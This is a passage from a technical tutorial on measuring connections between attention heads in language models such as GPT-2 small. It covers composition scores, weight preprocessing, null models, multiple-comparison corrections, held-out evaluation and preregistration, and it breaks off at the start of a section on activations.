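The pattern also depends on which layers the heads are in. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2 to 6 tend to couple strongly with heads in the next one to three layers, while heads in layers 7 to 11 mostly couple weakly with one another. Heads in layer 0 couple weakly with those in layers 1 to 7 but strongly with those in layers 10 and 11. A score that is ordinary for two heads in nearby middle layers could therefore be unusually high for two heads in late layers.

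### How one popular direction moves many scores

Let $s$ be a single direction in the stream. Suppose the writer has a share $a$ of its squared norm along $s$, the reader has a share $b$, and everything else about them is randomly oriented. The expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{d-1}.$$

If both shares are 5% and $d = 768$, this comes to 0.0037, nearly three times the chance level of 0.0013. The increase is the same for every pair of heads with those shares.

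The same direction can also lower scores. If a writer has 20% of its squared norm along $s$ and the reader has none, the expected score is $0.8/767$, or 20% below chance. So one shared direction can create super-coupled pairs among the heads that use it and avoidant pairs between those heads and the rest. The network may still have learned some of the avoidance to stop heads interfering with each other, but the census counts do not distinguish the two explanations.

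### LayerNorm and the way a model stores its weights

Some shared structure comes from how the weight file is organised. Components of GPT-2 do not read the stream directly. A step called LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the 768 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale $\gamma$, and adds a learned constant $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)x + \beta.$$

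Here $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of all ones. Only $\sigma(x)$ depends on the input in a complicated way, so a researcher can fold the rest into the weights. Each reading matrix $W$ becomes

$$\widetilde W = \left(I - \tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W,$$

and $\beta$ goes into a bias that the composition score ignores.

Folding matters because the split between $\gamma$ and $W$ is arbitrary. Doubling one of the scales and halving the matching row of $W$ leaves the model unchanged but alters any score computed from $W$ alone. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out more generally that inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between reader and writer preserves their product but changes the norms in the denominator of $C$. For example, $C = 0.71$ for a writer that writes only along the first axis and a reader that reads two axes equally. Tripling the reader's weight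 on the first axis and cutting the writer's to a third leaves the signal unchanged, but raises $C$ to 0.95 and the Projection Kernel from 0.5 to 0.9. LayerNorm rules out most such changes to the stream itself, because $\sigma(x)$ depends on the sizes of the coordinates, and folding removes the ambiguity between $\gamma$ and $W$.

Centring the writers deals with a different problem. LayerNorm removes whatever a writer adds equally to all coordinates, so no reader receives it, but it still counts in the writer's norm. If it made up 36% of a writer's squared norm, all of that writer's scores with folded readers would be 20% too low. Centring subtracts this part from the writing matrices, which doesn't change what any reader receives.

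Neither step changes the model's output. The factor $1/\sigma(x)$ remains, and it varies between tokens. It scales everything a reader receives at one position equally, so, as Wang notes, it doesn't affect the ranking of writers into a given reader.

The effect on $C$ is still large. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the 20 highest-scoring edges for each of the three routes in GPT-2 small, before and after folding and centring. With the Projection Kernel, 57 of the 60 edges stayed the same. With the composition score, only 16 did: one for Q-composition, four for K-composition and 11 for V-composition. Most of the original composition-score diagram therefore depended on how the file stored the weights. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, applied the preprocessing by default in the version they used, but current versions do not, so repeating an analysis with the default settings can give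 different edges. A list of edges is hard to interpret unless its author reports which weights were used.

Folding makes the scores describe what readers receive, but it does not remove shared structure and may add some. It multiplies all twelve heads in a layer by the same $\gamma$, so they all weight the same coordinates more heavily. This may be why many pairs in Yamagiwa and colleagues' diagram had high composition scores for both queries and keys after preprocessing.

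### A few dominant directions

The composition score weights each direction by how strongly the head uses it, so a few strong directions can determine the score. Yamagiwa and colleagues broke $C^2$ into its 4,096 terms for the top five pairs on each route in GPT-2 small and found that the largest 10 to 100 terms usually made up most of the total. If a head's strongest output direction is also one that many components share, that alone can give the head high scores throughout the network.

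In GPT-2 small, V-composition scores also tend to fall as the norms in the denominator rise, with a rank correlation of $-0.39$. The likely reason is that heads with large norms concentrate their weight in directions that the other head mostly ignores. Overall size can't explain the correlation, because multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves the score $C$ unchanged.

The Projection Kernel removes this weighting by comparing only subspaces. Across all pairs of heads, the two measures give similar rankings, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations drop to between $-0.25$ and 0.19. Researchers choose a circuit's edges from these top pairs, so the circuit they find depends largely on which measure they use.

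Yamagiwa and colleagues prefer the kernel. They checked how well high-scoring pairs recovered 36 heads that earlier work had tied to one task, in which the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. This is some evidence for the kernel, but they acknowledge that one task is a narrow basis for choosing a measure.

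The kernel's weakness is that it counts barely used directions as fully as important ones. Wang gives the example of a key direction that the head's queries never match, so it has no effect on attention. The composition score uses the full QK matrix, so it gives this direction almost no weight, while a measure built from $W_K$ alone counts it in full. The kernel also doesn't remove directions that many heads share, and any such direction that two heads both contain adds a whole unit to their overlap.

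### Directions that the activations favour

Both measures ignore how large activations typically are along each direction. The Frobenius norm treats all inputs as equally likely, but real activations are anisotropic, meaning that they vary far more along some directions than others. Part of this comes from a common mean, a vector present in the stream on nearly every token, and part comes from outlier dimensions, individual coordinates with unusually large values. In GPT-2 small, the two largest are coordinates 447 and 138. Wang reports that a single dimension accounts for 43% of the stream's variance in GPT-Neo-125M.

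*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) uses a quick check for outliers. It divides the largest coordinate by the standard deviation of all the coordinates and compares the result with $\sqrt{2\log d}$, which is roughly the maximum to expect from normally distributed values (about 3.6 when $d = 768$).

One way to take anisotropy into account is to keep it in the null model. Bushnaq and colleagues subtract the mean activation, find the principal axes along which activations vary, and scale each head's weights by the variation along each axis. They then put random matrices through the same scaling to get a baseline. Their measure has no formula for this baseline, so they simulate it. For $C^2$, if both sides have many directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the baseline is roughly

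$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}.$$

When activations vary equally in every direction, this equals $1/d$, as before. With 43% of the variance in one dimension, it is at least $0.43^2 = 0.185$, about 140 times the usual chance level. Two unrelated heads would then score above 0.4 on average. Weighting by data without adjusting the null would make almost every pair look connected.

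The adjusted baseline depends on the texts used to collect the activations. Subtracting the mean also removes constant signals, which can matter because later components may rely on them as they would on a bias.

A paired comparison can cancel some of the shared structure without estimating it. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* measures the cosine similarity between a head's output at one position and the value vector at that same position. A component common to all of the head's values would inflate this cosine, so the paper subtracts the cosine between the output and the value at a randomly chosen earlier position, which also contains the common component. It notes that this controls for alignment with earlier values but not for other kinds of anisotropy.

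### Projecting out shared directions

A more drastic remedy is to remove the shared directions before scoring. If the orthonormal columns of $V$ span these directions, the researcher multiplies every matrix by $I - VV^\top$ on the side that reads from or writes to the residual stream, then recomputes the scores. This removes any overlap that came only from the shared directions.

The danger is that many components may share a direction because it carries something important. Wang added up the normalised Gram matrices of all the heads' weight matrices, the token embedding and the other input and output matrices, and took the ten directions with the largest total. From these he picked the two most associated with position, relative to token content, and deleted them from the stream while the model ran. He measured copying by how much the model's predictions improved when a block of random tokens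 appeared a second time. In GPT-2 small, the deletion removed 92% of this improvement, compared with 0.2% for deleting two random directions.

Projecting out those two directions to clean up the scores would remove space that the induction circuit needs, and might make the edge from the previous-token head to the induction head disappear. Deleting the two outlier coordinates instead destroyed 58% of the improvement in GPT-2 small but left copying almost intact in GPT-2 large, so the effect of removing a direction has to be checked in each model.

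Token embeddings present the same difficulty on a larger scale. Wang found that heads and neurons in every layer read them more than chance predicts. Among neurons, the share above chance minus the share below rises from 8 percentage points in layer 0 to 88 in layer 11. If a head writes in directions that the embedding also uses, it will overlap with every component that reads token embeddings, whether or not those components use what the head adds.

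Projecting out the entire embedding would leave practically nothing, because GPT-2's roughly 50,000 token vectors span practically the whole residual stream. Removing only the embedding's leading directions would leave more, but a previous-token head passes on the identity of a token, so this could erase the signal it was meant to isolate.

### Writers that score high with every reader

Sometimes it is enough to correct for the result of shared directions without finding the directions themselves. Suppose two writers have these composition scores with three readers:

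| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Writer mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Writer B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Reader mean | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Ranked by score, A's edge to reader 3 comes first. But A scores high with everyone, and so does reader 3. To see what is specific to a pair, subtract the writer's mean and the reader's mean, then add back the overall mean, which the two subtractions removed twice:

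$$r_{wr} = C_{wr} - \bar C_{w\cdot} - \bar C_{\cdot r} + \bar C.$$

A's top edge becomes $0.11 - 0.10 - 0.10 + 0.08 = -0.01$. B's edge to the same reader becomes $0.09 - 0.06 - 0.10 + 0.08 = +0.01$ and is now the highest in the table. With only two writers, the remainders for each reader must be equal in size and opposite in sign, so this correction needs many writers to be very informative about any one of them.

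Subtracting each writer's mean assumes that its general level is uninteresting. In Yamagiwa and colleagues' diagram of GPT-2 small, heads L4H7 and L4H11 both overlap strongly with the keys of many later heads. L4H11 is the previous-token head, a known source for the induction heads, so its broad influence on later keys is partly expected. L4H7 attends almost entirely to its own position and may mostly pass on what the residual stream already carries. The researchers say that telling the two apart needs further work. The subtraction would shrink the edges of both heads, though only L4H11 is known to have a good reason for being a hub.

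The raw score is worth reporting alongside the remainder, because a high raw score with a remainder near zero suggests a writer that broadcasts widely or a reader that takes in a lot from everywhere. Degree-preserving rewiring handles a similar problem after the edges have been drawn, by shuffling them while keeping the number of edges at each node the same.

### The empirical null

Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution about significance tests, and that caution also applies when comparing types of weight pairing. Their random-subspace curve is the same for every type and does not account for training, so rejecting it may not show how the types differ. To compare the types, they recommend a baseline built from the observed weights.

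Wang's method for choosing edges uses such a baseline. It follows an idea that the statistician Bradley Efron described in 2004 for studies that run thousands of tests at once. If there is no real effect in most of the tests, the middle of the observed scores shows how scores are distributed without one, including any background that theory left out. The researcher fits a null distribution to that middle and looks for scores far outside it.

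Wang first sorts the candidate edges into groups, or strata. Each stratum holds one type of connection at one layer distance, such as K-composition with the writer three layers before the reader. GPT-2 small has 33 strata for its heads, one for each of three routes and 11 distances. Within a stratum he computes the median score and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from that median. An edge then gets the score

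$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}}.$$

The factor 1.4826 converts the MAD into a standard deviation when the scores follow a normal curve.

Suppose a stratum has a median of 0.050 and a MAD of 0.004, while random rotation gives 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.001. A pair at the median is 14 standard deviations above random rotation but has $z = 0$ relative to its stratum, because half the stratum scores at least as high. A pair at 0.070 has $z = 3.4$ and might justify an edge. After correcting for the number of tests, Wang keeps edges in GPT-2 small above thresholds between 2.8 and 3.2. This leaves 1,051 of 28,512 candidates, or 3.7%, instead of nearly half.

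The median and the MAD matter because strong edges barely change them. For example, if 95% of the scores in a stratum are background with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% are real edges centred 10 units higher, the standard deviation of the whole stratum is 2.4. A score 3 units above the background then gets a z-score of only 1.0 with the ordinary mean and standard deviation, but 2.8 with the median and the MAD. Wang found that in GPT-2 small, the strongest edges inflated the ordinary estimate of spread by up to five times, and that using the ordinary mean and standard deviation would have removed 61% of the selected edges.

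Stratifying the empirical null by distance and type does not correct for writer and reader effects, because a writer that scores high with every reader will still score high in every stratum. A stratum also mixes heads with different effective ranks, and heads with a few dominant directions reach extreme scores more easily. Some strata are small. Only 144 pairs per route span the full 11 layers, so the estimated spread for those pairs would be uncertain by about 10% even if the scores were perfectly normal.

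### When real edges are common

The empirical null assumes that real edges are rare. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the background follows a normal curve and all the real edges score well above it. An edge 3 standard deviations above the centre of the background would receive these z-scores:

| Share of real edges in the stratum | z-score from median and MAD |
|---|---|
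| 5% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 0.7 |

As real edges become common, they raise both the median and the MAD. The method then errs on the side of caution by treating real edges as background.

The selection method assumes that real edges are rare, so the 3.7% of edges it selected in GPT-2 small is consistent with rarity but can't establish it. In Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B the share is 7.6%, about twice as high. Wang also repeated the GPT-2 selection with the interquartile range in place of the MAD and got 987 edges, 986 of which were among the original 1,051. The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but both estimates rely on the middle half of the scores, so both would be wrong if real edges filled it.

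Neurons allow a better check. The middle of their score distribution closely matches the exact distribution for random directions, as expected if aligned neuron pairs are rare. For heads, the middle of the distribution is far from random, which could reflect shared directions that aren't specific to any pair, or many weak but real connections. The empirical null treats both as background, so it identifies edges that are exceptional among trained pairs and may miss pairs that communicate.

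For connections from the token embedding, the assumption is wrong. Nearly every head reads the embedding, so the median score in such a stratum is the score of a typical real connection, and the method would give that connection a z-score of zero. Wang returns to random rotations here, but they don't account for the anisotropy that makes high scores easy to reach, so they would produce too many significant results. He therefore reports only how strongly each component reads the embedding and selects no edges from the embedding.

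## Correcting for the number of connections searched

A score that is rare among trained pairs can still occur by chance when a researcher checks thousands of pairs. GPT-2 small has 28,512 candidate head-to-head edges. If none of them were real and a researcher tested each at the usual threshold of 0.05, about 1,426 would pass by chance. Brain-imaging researchers demonstrated this problem when they found "activity" in a dead salmon without correcting for the number of tests. Researchers can correct for it by making the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The standard procedures differ in how much stricter they make it and in which error they limit.

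### Four procedures

Suppose ten candidate edges have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030, 0.048, 0.21, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.82. Without correction, the first six are significant at the 0.05 level. If none of the edges were real, ten independent tests at that level would produce at least one false edge 40% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, $m$. Here a p-value must be at most $0.05/10 = 0.005$, and two pass. The probability of at least one false edge, called the family-wise error rate, cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most $m \times 0.05/m = 0.05$. This limit holds however the tests depend on one another. Holm's refinement goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and divides 0.05 by the number of tests remaining (10, then 9, and so on). It has the same guarantee, never selects fewer edges, and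 also selects two here.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false edges among those selected. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m},$$

and selects the $k$ smallest, where $q$ is the FDR the researcher will accept. A cut-off $t$ lets through at most $mt$ false edges on average, so if $k$ edges pass, the false share is roughly $mt/k$ at most. With the cut-off at 0.019, this is $10 \times 0.019/4 = 4.75\%$. Moving it to 0.030 gives 6%, and moving it to 0.048 gives 8%, so at $q = 0.05$ the procedure selects four edges. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent, which means roughly that a low p-value for one false edge does not make low p-values elsewhere less likely.

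Benjamini–Yekutieli removes the need for that condition by dividing every limit by $H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. For ten tests, $H_m$ is 2.93, and only one edge passes.

| Procedure | What it limits to 5% | Dependence it allows | Edges selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | the chance of error in each test | any | 6 |
| Bonferroni | the chance of even one false edge | any | 2 |
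| Benjamini–Hochberg | the expected share of false edges | none or positive | 4 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | the expected share of false edges | any | 1 |

Benjamini–Yekutieli selects fewer edges than Bonferroni here, even though Bonferroni's guarantee is stronger. (If the chance of any false edge is at most 5%, the expected false share is too.) Benjamini–Yekutieli is more lenient only when it selects more than $H_m$ edges, which means at least 11 with 28,512 candidates.

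A fourth procedure compares every edge with the highest score in a randomised network. To test head pairs against random orientation, for example, a researcher could:

1. Apply one random rotation to all the writing matrices together and leave the reading matrices alone.
2. Compute the z-scores of all 28,512 pairs and record the highest.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the edges whose observed z-score exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

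This limits the family-wise error rate to 5%. Unlike Bonferroni, it accounts for the dependence between edges, because a single rotation preserves the overlaps among writers and among readers. If the edges are strongly correlated, the cut-off is lower, as if there were fewer tests. The procedure needs z-scores instead of raw composition scores, since otherwise the pairs with a few dominant directions would set the maximum. It also assumes that real edges do not change how the remaining scores vary together.

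For neurons, Wang calculated a cut-off of this kind without simulation, a 95% limit of 0.231 on the largest random cosine. For heads, the procedure is a fairly weak test, because nearly half of the pairs in GPT-2 small score well above the level expected from random orientation. Applying it to the empirical null would require randomised networks that keep the shared structure of trained heads but contain no specific connections, and there is no agreed way to generate them.

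### What 1,051 selected edges promise

Wang selected the 1,051 head edges of GPT-2 small with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at $q = 0.05$. He ran it separately on each of the three routes, so each family has 9,504 candidates. The cut-offs lie between the 99.75th and 99.94th percentiles of the fitted background distributions, or p-values between about 0.0025 and 0.0006. A Bonferroni correction across all three families would require a p-value of 0.00000175, or a z-score of 4.64, whereas Wang's cut-offs are z-scores of 2.8 to 3.2.

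If the p-values are valid, about 53 of the 1,051 edges should be false on average. This is an upper estimate because the procedure counts every candidate as potentially false. The average is over hypothetical repetitions, so the number in this network could be much higher or lower.

The false edges are also unlikely to be spread evenly through the list. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Boundary FDR Control under Arbitrary Dependence*, describe how weak candidates can "hitchhike" on strong ones, because every strong edge raises $k$ and so loosens the limit $kq/m$ for the weakest. In a dataset from a gene-knockout screen, with the FDR held to 20%, they found that up to eight of the last ten selections may be false. Their alternative limits the probability that the weakest $k$ selections are all false, however the tests depend on one another. This matters for circuit diagrams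 because the strongest edges are often already known, such as those from L4H11 to the induction heads, while a newly proposed edge may be close to the cut-off.

### Fitted tails and shared heads

Wang converts each edge's z-score to a p-value using a normal curve fitted to the middle of the scores. This means reading probabilities of around one in a thousand from the curve's tail, where small departures from normality matter a lot. If the background followed a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, whose tails are only somewhat heavier, about 180 background edges would pass instead of 53. Similarly, a background with a skewness of 0.20, as in the sampled rotation null for L4H7 and L8H10, would be nearly twice as likely as a normal one to exceed a z-score of 2.9.

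Counting scores in the lower tail gives a rough check, because a symmetric background should produce about as many scores below the negative cut-off as above the positive one. In GPT-2 small, Wang found 28 pairs below the negative cut-off, where a normal curve allows up to 53. In Pythia-2.8B he found 5,229, which is fewer than 5% of the 115,164 selected edges (5,758). These counts make heavy symmetric tails less likely, but they don't rule out skew, because a background with a short lower tail and a long upper one would produce few low scores and many high ones. Nearly all the low-scoring pairs are V-composition, so K- and Q-composition may have this kind of skew. Some of the low V-composition scores could also reflect avoidance that the network has learned.

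The other condition concerns dependence between edge scores. L4H11 is the writer in 84 candidate K-composition edges. Suppose a writer has no specific connections, but its scores with every reader are one standard deviation higher than usual because it uses popular directions. Each of its edges is then about 15 times as likely to exceed 2.9, and 84 edges would produce 2.4 false ones on average instead of 0.16. These false edges all share the same writer, so it looks like a hub.

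Dependence of this sort is positive, and Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid under it. But negative dependence is also possible, since two writers that use perpendicular directions cannot both align with a reader that reads along only one direction. Under the worst possible dependence, the bound on the false discovery rate for each route rises by a factor of $H_{9504} = 9.7$, from 5% to 49%. Real networks are probably far from that worst case. A cautious researcher can also run Benjamini–Yekutieli and see which edges remain.

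Heads in one layer share inputs, so treating them as independent evidence exaggerates the significance of any claim about them. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) therefore shuffles the labels "retrieval head" and "other head" only within layers, 10,000 times. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), 94 of 96 heads across four layers pass at an FDR of 0.05. In the layer of interest, 23 of 24 heads shift in the predicted direction, but so do 21 and 20 of 24 in two of the comparison layers. Correcting for multiple comparisons can't help here, because the claim is about a layer and the study measured only four layers, so the paper gives no p-value for it.

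### The cost of sampled nulls

Correction takes a lot of computation when the null distribution comes from simulation. The smallest p-value that $B$ draws can give is $1/(B+1)$, and Bonferroni correction over 28,512 edges requires a p-value of at most $0.05/28{,}512$. Each edge therefore needs at least 570,239 draws, or about 16 billion for the whole network. At that minimum, an edge passes only if it scores higher than every draw.

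Benjamini–Hochberg can work with fewer draws per edge if many edges pass together. With 1,000 draws per edge, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, and the limit $kq/m$ reaches that value only at $k = 570$. The procedure therefore selects either at least 570 edges or none. If a network had 200 very strong edges and no other real ones, it would select none.

Three shortcuts avoid most of the sampling. The best is an exact formula for the null distribution, which exists for pairs of neurons but not for pairs of heads.

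Another shortcut is to pool the null draws across pairs. If a researcher rotates each of the 9,504 K-composition pairs 100 times and standardises the results, the pool holds 950,400 null z-scores, enough to estimate p-values as small as about one in a million. This assumes that every pair has the same null distribution after standardisation. The assumption fails when some heads have a few dominant singular values and others don't. Pooling only pairs with similar effective ranks reduces the error.

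The third is to fit a curve to the largest draws and extend it. If a share $s$ of the draws exceeds some high value $u$, a common model for the tail is

$$P(T > t) \approx s\left(1 + \frac{\xi\,(t-u)}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale of the tail and $\xi$ its shape. The shape matters enormously. Suppose the true null is normal and a researcher assumes an exponential tail ($\xi = 0$) above the top 2.5% of draws. At a z-score of 4.64 the fitted p-value is then about 12 times too large. That error is at least on the safe side, but a tail that is too thin would produce false edges.

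Tests that compare a network's behaviour across inputs also have a limit on how small their p-values can be. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, suppresses one neuron or a group of neurons in a small network and tests whether another neuron's activation changes consistently. With $n$ inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $2^{-n}$, which occurs when every change has the same sign. Bonferroni correction over the 56 ordered pairs of eight neurons at a level of 0.01 requires at least 13 inputs, so the graphs built from eight inputs contained no edges. By the same formula, testing 28,512 edges at 0.05 would require only 20 inputs. Detecting realistic effects takes more inputs. If a neuron responds strongly on half of the inputs and not at all on the rest, Bleher estimates that about 70 are needed for an even chance of finding the edge.

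### How recent studies correct

Most circuit-discovery methods rank edges without testing them, and those that do test often leave out correction. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) keeps an edge if a 95% confidence interval for its score lies clear of a threshold. It computes the scores on $\tau$ bootstrap samples, meaning datasets drawn with replacement from the original, and uses the interval

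$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}.$$

With a threshold of zero, a correct 95% interval would let through about 1,600 edges with no effect when applied to the 32,491 edges in a common graph of GPT-2 small. The filter's interval is much too narrow and would let through more. The spread $\sigma_e$ between bootstrap samples already measures the uncertainty of the score, so dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ makes the interval shrink as the researcher runs more samples. With 100 samples, about 84% of edges with no effect would pass. The filter may still improve a circuit by removing the least consistent edges, which was its purpose, but its 95% level does not indicate how many of the remaining edges are false.

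Bleher's study applies a Bonferroni correction at 0.01 separately to the pairs of neurons and to each size of larger group. In the two handcrafted networks, Benjamini–Hochberg, Benjamini–Yekutieli and no correction gave the same edges, because several orders of magnitude separated the accepted p-values from the rejected ones. A minimum effect size mattered more, since correction does not remove effects that are real but trivially small. Requiring even a very small change in activation left between 6 and 16 connections per graph, while counting any nonzero change gave between 28 and 90, and some of those graphs were still growing as Bleher added inputs.

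Other researchers correct for multiple comparisons at a coarser level than individual edges. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 for comparisons between circuits extracted from common and rare tokens. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the same correction to 18 combinations of model and intervention, and 14 have adjusted p-values below 0.05.

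The choice of which tests to include in a correction matters as much as the choice of formula. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines models that make predictions from tables, runs a joint Benjamini–Hochberg check on 30 headline results that were all already significant, and leaves out two borderline failures. All 30 pass, but the check could not have failed, because Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 accepts every test when all the p-values are below 0.05. The study also uses Holm and Bonferroni corrections within groups of related tests, where failure was possible. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) handles this better by correcting across all 95 of its confirmatory tests and publishing a register with one row per test.

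*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs instead of p-values to select features. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into thousands of learned features, 32,000 in the paper's example. Knockoffs are synthetic copies of these features that keep their correlations but have no link of their own to the outcome. A real feature should predict the outcome better than its copy, and the number of copies that predict better than their originals gives a rough estimate of how many selected features are false. The same idea might work for edges if someone could build convincing synthetic edges.

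### Tests that nobody counts

A correction covers the tests that a researcher reports, but researchers run many others along the way. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of someone who tries fifteen prompts before settling on one. This isn't dishonest, since developing a prompt is part of designing an experiment. But if the effect doesn't exist and the fifteen attempts are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one will reach $p < 0.05$.

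In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of discovery method, ablation type, metric, size threshold, prompt variant and random seed on one task in GPT-2 small, naming the person who receives something. Every option came from published software. Mahale summarised each resulting circuit by its size and the layers it mostly used. The summaries from two randomly chosen combinations differed 73% of the time. The most common summary, from 41% of the circuits, described a large circuit mostly in the early layers, and the next, from 28%, described a small circuit mostly in the late layers. A researcher who expected either result could have found defensible settings that produced it.

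The choice of metric had the largest effect on the statements, though holding it constant only reduced the disagreement to 59%. Differences in circuit size account for much of the remaining disagreement. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers they used, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The metric also affected whether a combination produced a circuit. Nearly every combination did under one metric, but only 22% did under another. Changing the seed or the prompt variant made little difference.

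Dividing 0.05 by 15,840 would be wrong because the combinations overlap heavily and are not a random sample. Mahale instead reports the whole grid, without computing p-values across the combinations. Similarly, *CIRCUS* (2026) records how often each individual edge appears across a range of settings.

When the search is small enough to repeat on shuffled data, a permutation test can correct for it. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tests whether the four heads that matter most in an ablation experiment on Gemma 4 31B also score highly for copying text. All four are among the top 38 of 192 heads, which would happen by chance with probability 0.0013. But the p-value depends on the cut-off. Three of the four are in the top 30 ($p = 0.012$), and only one is in the top 15 ($p = 0.28$). The paper therefore shuffles the scores many times and takes the best result from three cut-offs in each shuffle, which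 raises the p-value to 0.0037. Also searching over three kinds of score raises it to 0.0133, which is ten times the original value but still below 0.05.

A list of the top $k$ edges ranks them but does not test whether they are unusual, which requires a null model. Yamagiwa and colleagues' diagram shows the 20 highest-scoring edges for each route, but the same rule would return 20 edges per route from a network with random weights.

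Researchers also change the significance level after seeing the results, for example by raising the FDR from 0.05 to 0.10 because too few edges passed. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) points out that p-values support a stated error rate only if the level was fixed beforehand. E-values let a researcher choose the level afterwards, usually with some loss of power. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic. Under the null hypothesis, its average is at most 1, so it reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time.

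### Scoring a circuit on the data that selected it

Suppose all 28,512 edges have no effect on a task, and a researcher measures each effect on the same prompts with a standard error of 1. The 100 highest measurements will average about 3.0, but the same edges will average about zero on new prompts. Selection also inflates the measured effects of real edges, though by less, because an edge is more likely to make the list when noise has raised its score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that selection also amplifies noise, since a small change in a score can decide whether an edge is in the circuit.

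The remedy is to select edges on one set of prompts and measure the circuit on another. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers generally add top-ranked edges until the circuit reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%, on a held-out test set. This uses the test set to choose how many edges to keep, though not to rank them. A circuit stopped at 80% therefore scores about 80% on the test set by construction, and it may score lower on other prompts. To get an unbiased figure, the researcher needs a third set, used only once, after the circuit is fixed. This set should also include prompts with different wording, because changing only the names in a sentence template adds little new data.

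Cross-fitting uses all the data, which helps when there are too few to set some aside. The researcher fits the model on one part, tests the edges on the rest, then swaps the parts and combines the results. Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, use it to infer connections from neural recordings of the worm *C. elegans*. They wanted to keep the worm's known wiring for checking the results, so they instead chose the model settings that gave the largest ratio of the average edge score on the real recordings to the average after shuffling the order of events in time.

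Held-out testing is harder for scores based only on weights, because a trained network has one set of weights and every edge score uses all of it. A researcher can instead test the selected edges in a network trained from a different random seed, or use another kind of evidence. For example, Wang identified the induction heads from their behaviour and then checked whether his weight-based ranking led to L4H11.

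### Fixing the rules in advance

Researchers who name a hypothesis before looking at the data don't need to correct for a search, because they haven't done one. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) names two of a layer's 32 heads in advance, and those heads have the two largest effects. There are 496 possible pairs of heads, so the probability of this happening by chance is 1/496, or about 0.002. If the researchers had picked the two heads after seeing the effects, the ranking would not be evidence, since some pair always has the two largest effects.

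To preregister an analysis, the researcher records the hypotheses, thresholds and code before running the decisive experiment. For an edge search, this would include the score, the weight preprocessing, the null model, the family of tests and the target false discovery rate. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that numerical thresholds make a claim easier to refute, because a researcher who misses one can't quietly replace the claim with a weaker version.

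Some studies enforce the rule in software. In two of the three studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), the program would not open the test data unless it found a committed and unaltered preregistration. The paper marks each result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) publishes a similar table, which labels a gain of 6.4 percentage points "unclear" because the preregistered threshold was 8.25. Without that threshold, the paper could easily have presented the gain as a success.

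Preregistration can't make a poor null model valid, and it suits confirmation better than discovery. A researcher who is still looking for candidate edges can reasonably skip the correction if they label the edges as candidates and report how many they searched. Elhage and colleagues used the composition score in this way. Follow-up tests then need correcting only for the number of candidates tested. If a researcher tests the top 20 of 28,512 edges by ablation on new prompts, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and a simulated null needs only 399 draws per edge.

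## Whether a connection in the weights carries signal

An edge can remain significant after every correction for multiple testing and still carry no information. A score computed from the weights shows how strongly a writer could affect a reader, but the actual effect also depends on the text. The writer may add almost nothing to the residual stream on the inputs where the reader responds, or other writers may add so much along the same directions that the first writer's contribution makes no difference.

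A researcher can check whether the writer and reader are active on the same text, measure how much of the reader's input comes from the writer, and then cut the connection between them to see what changes.

### Activity at both ends

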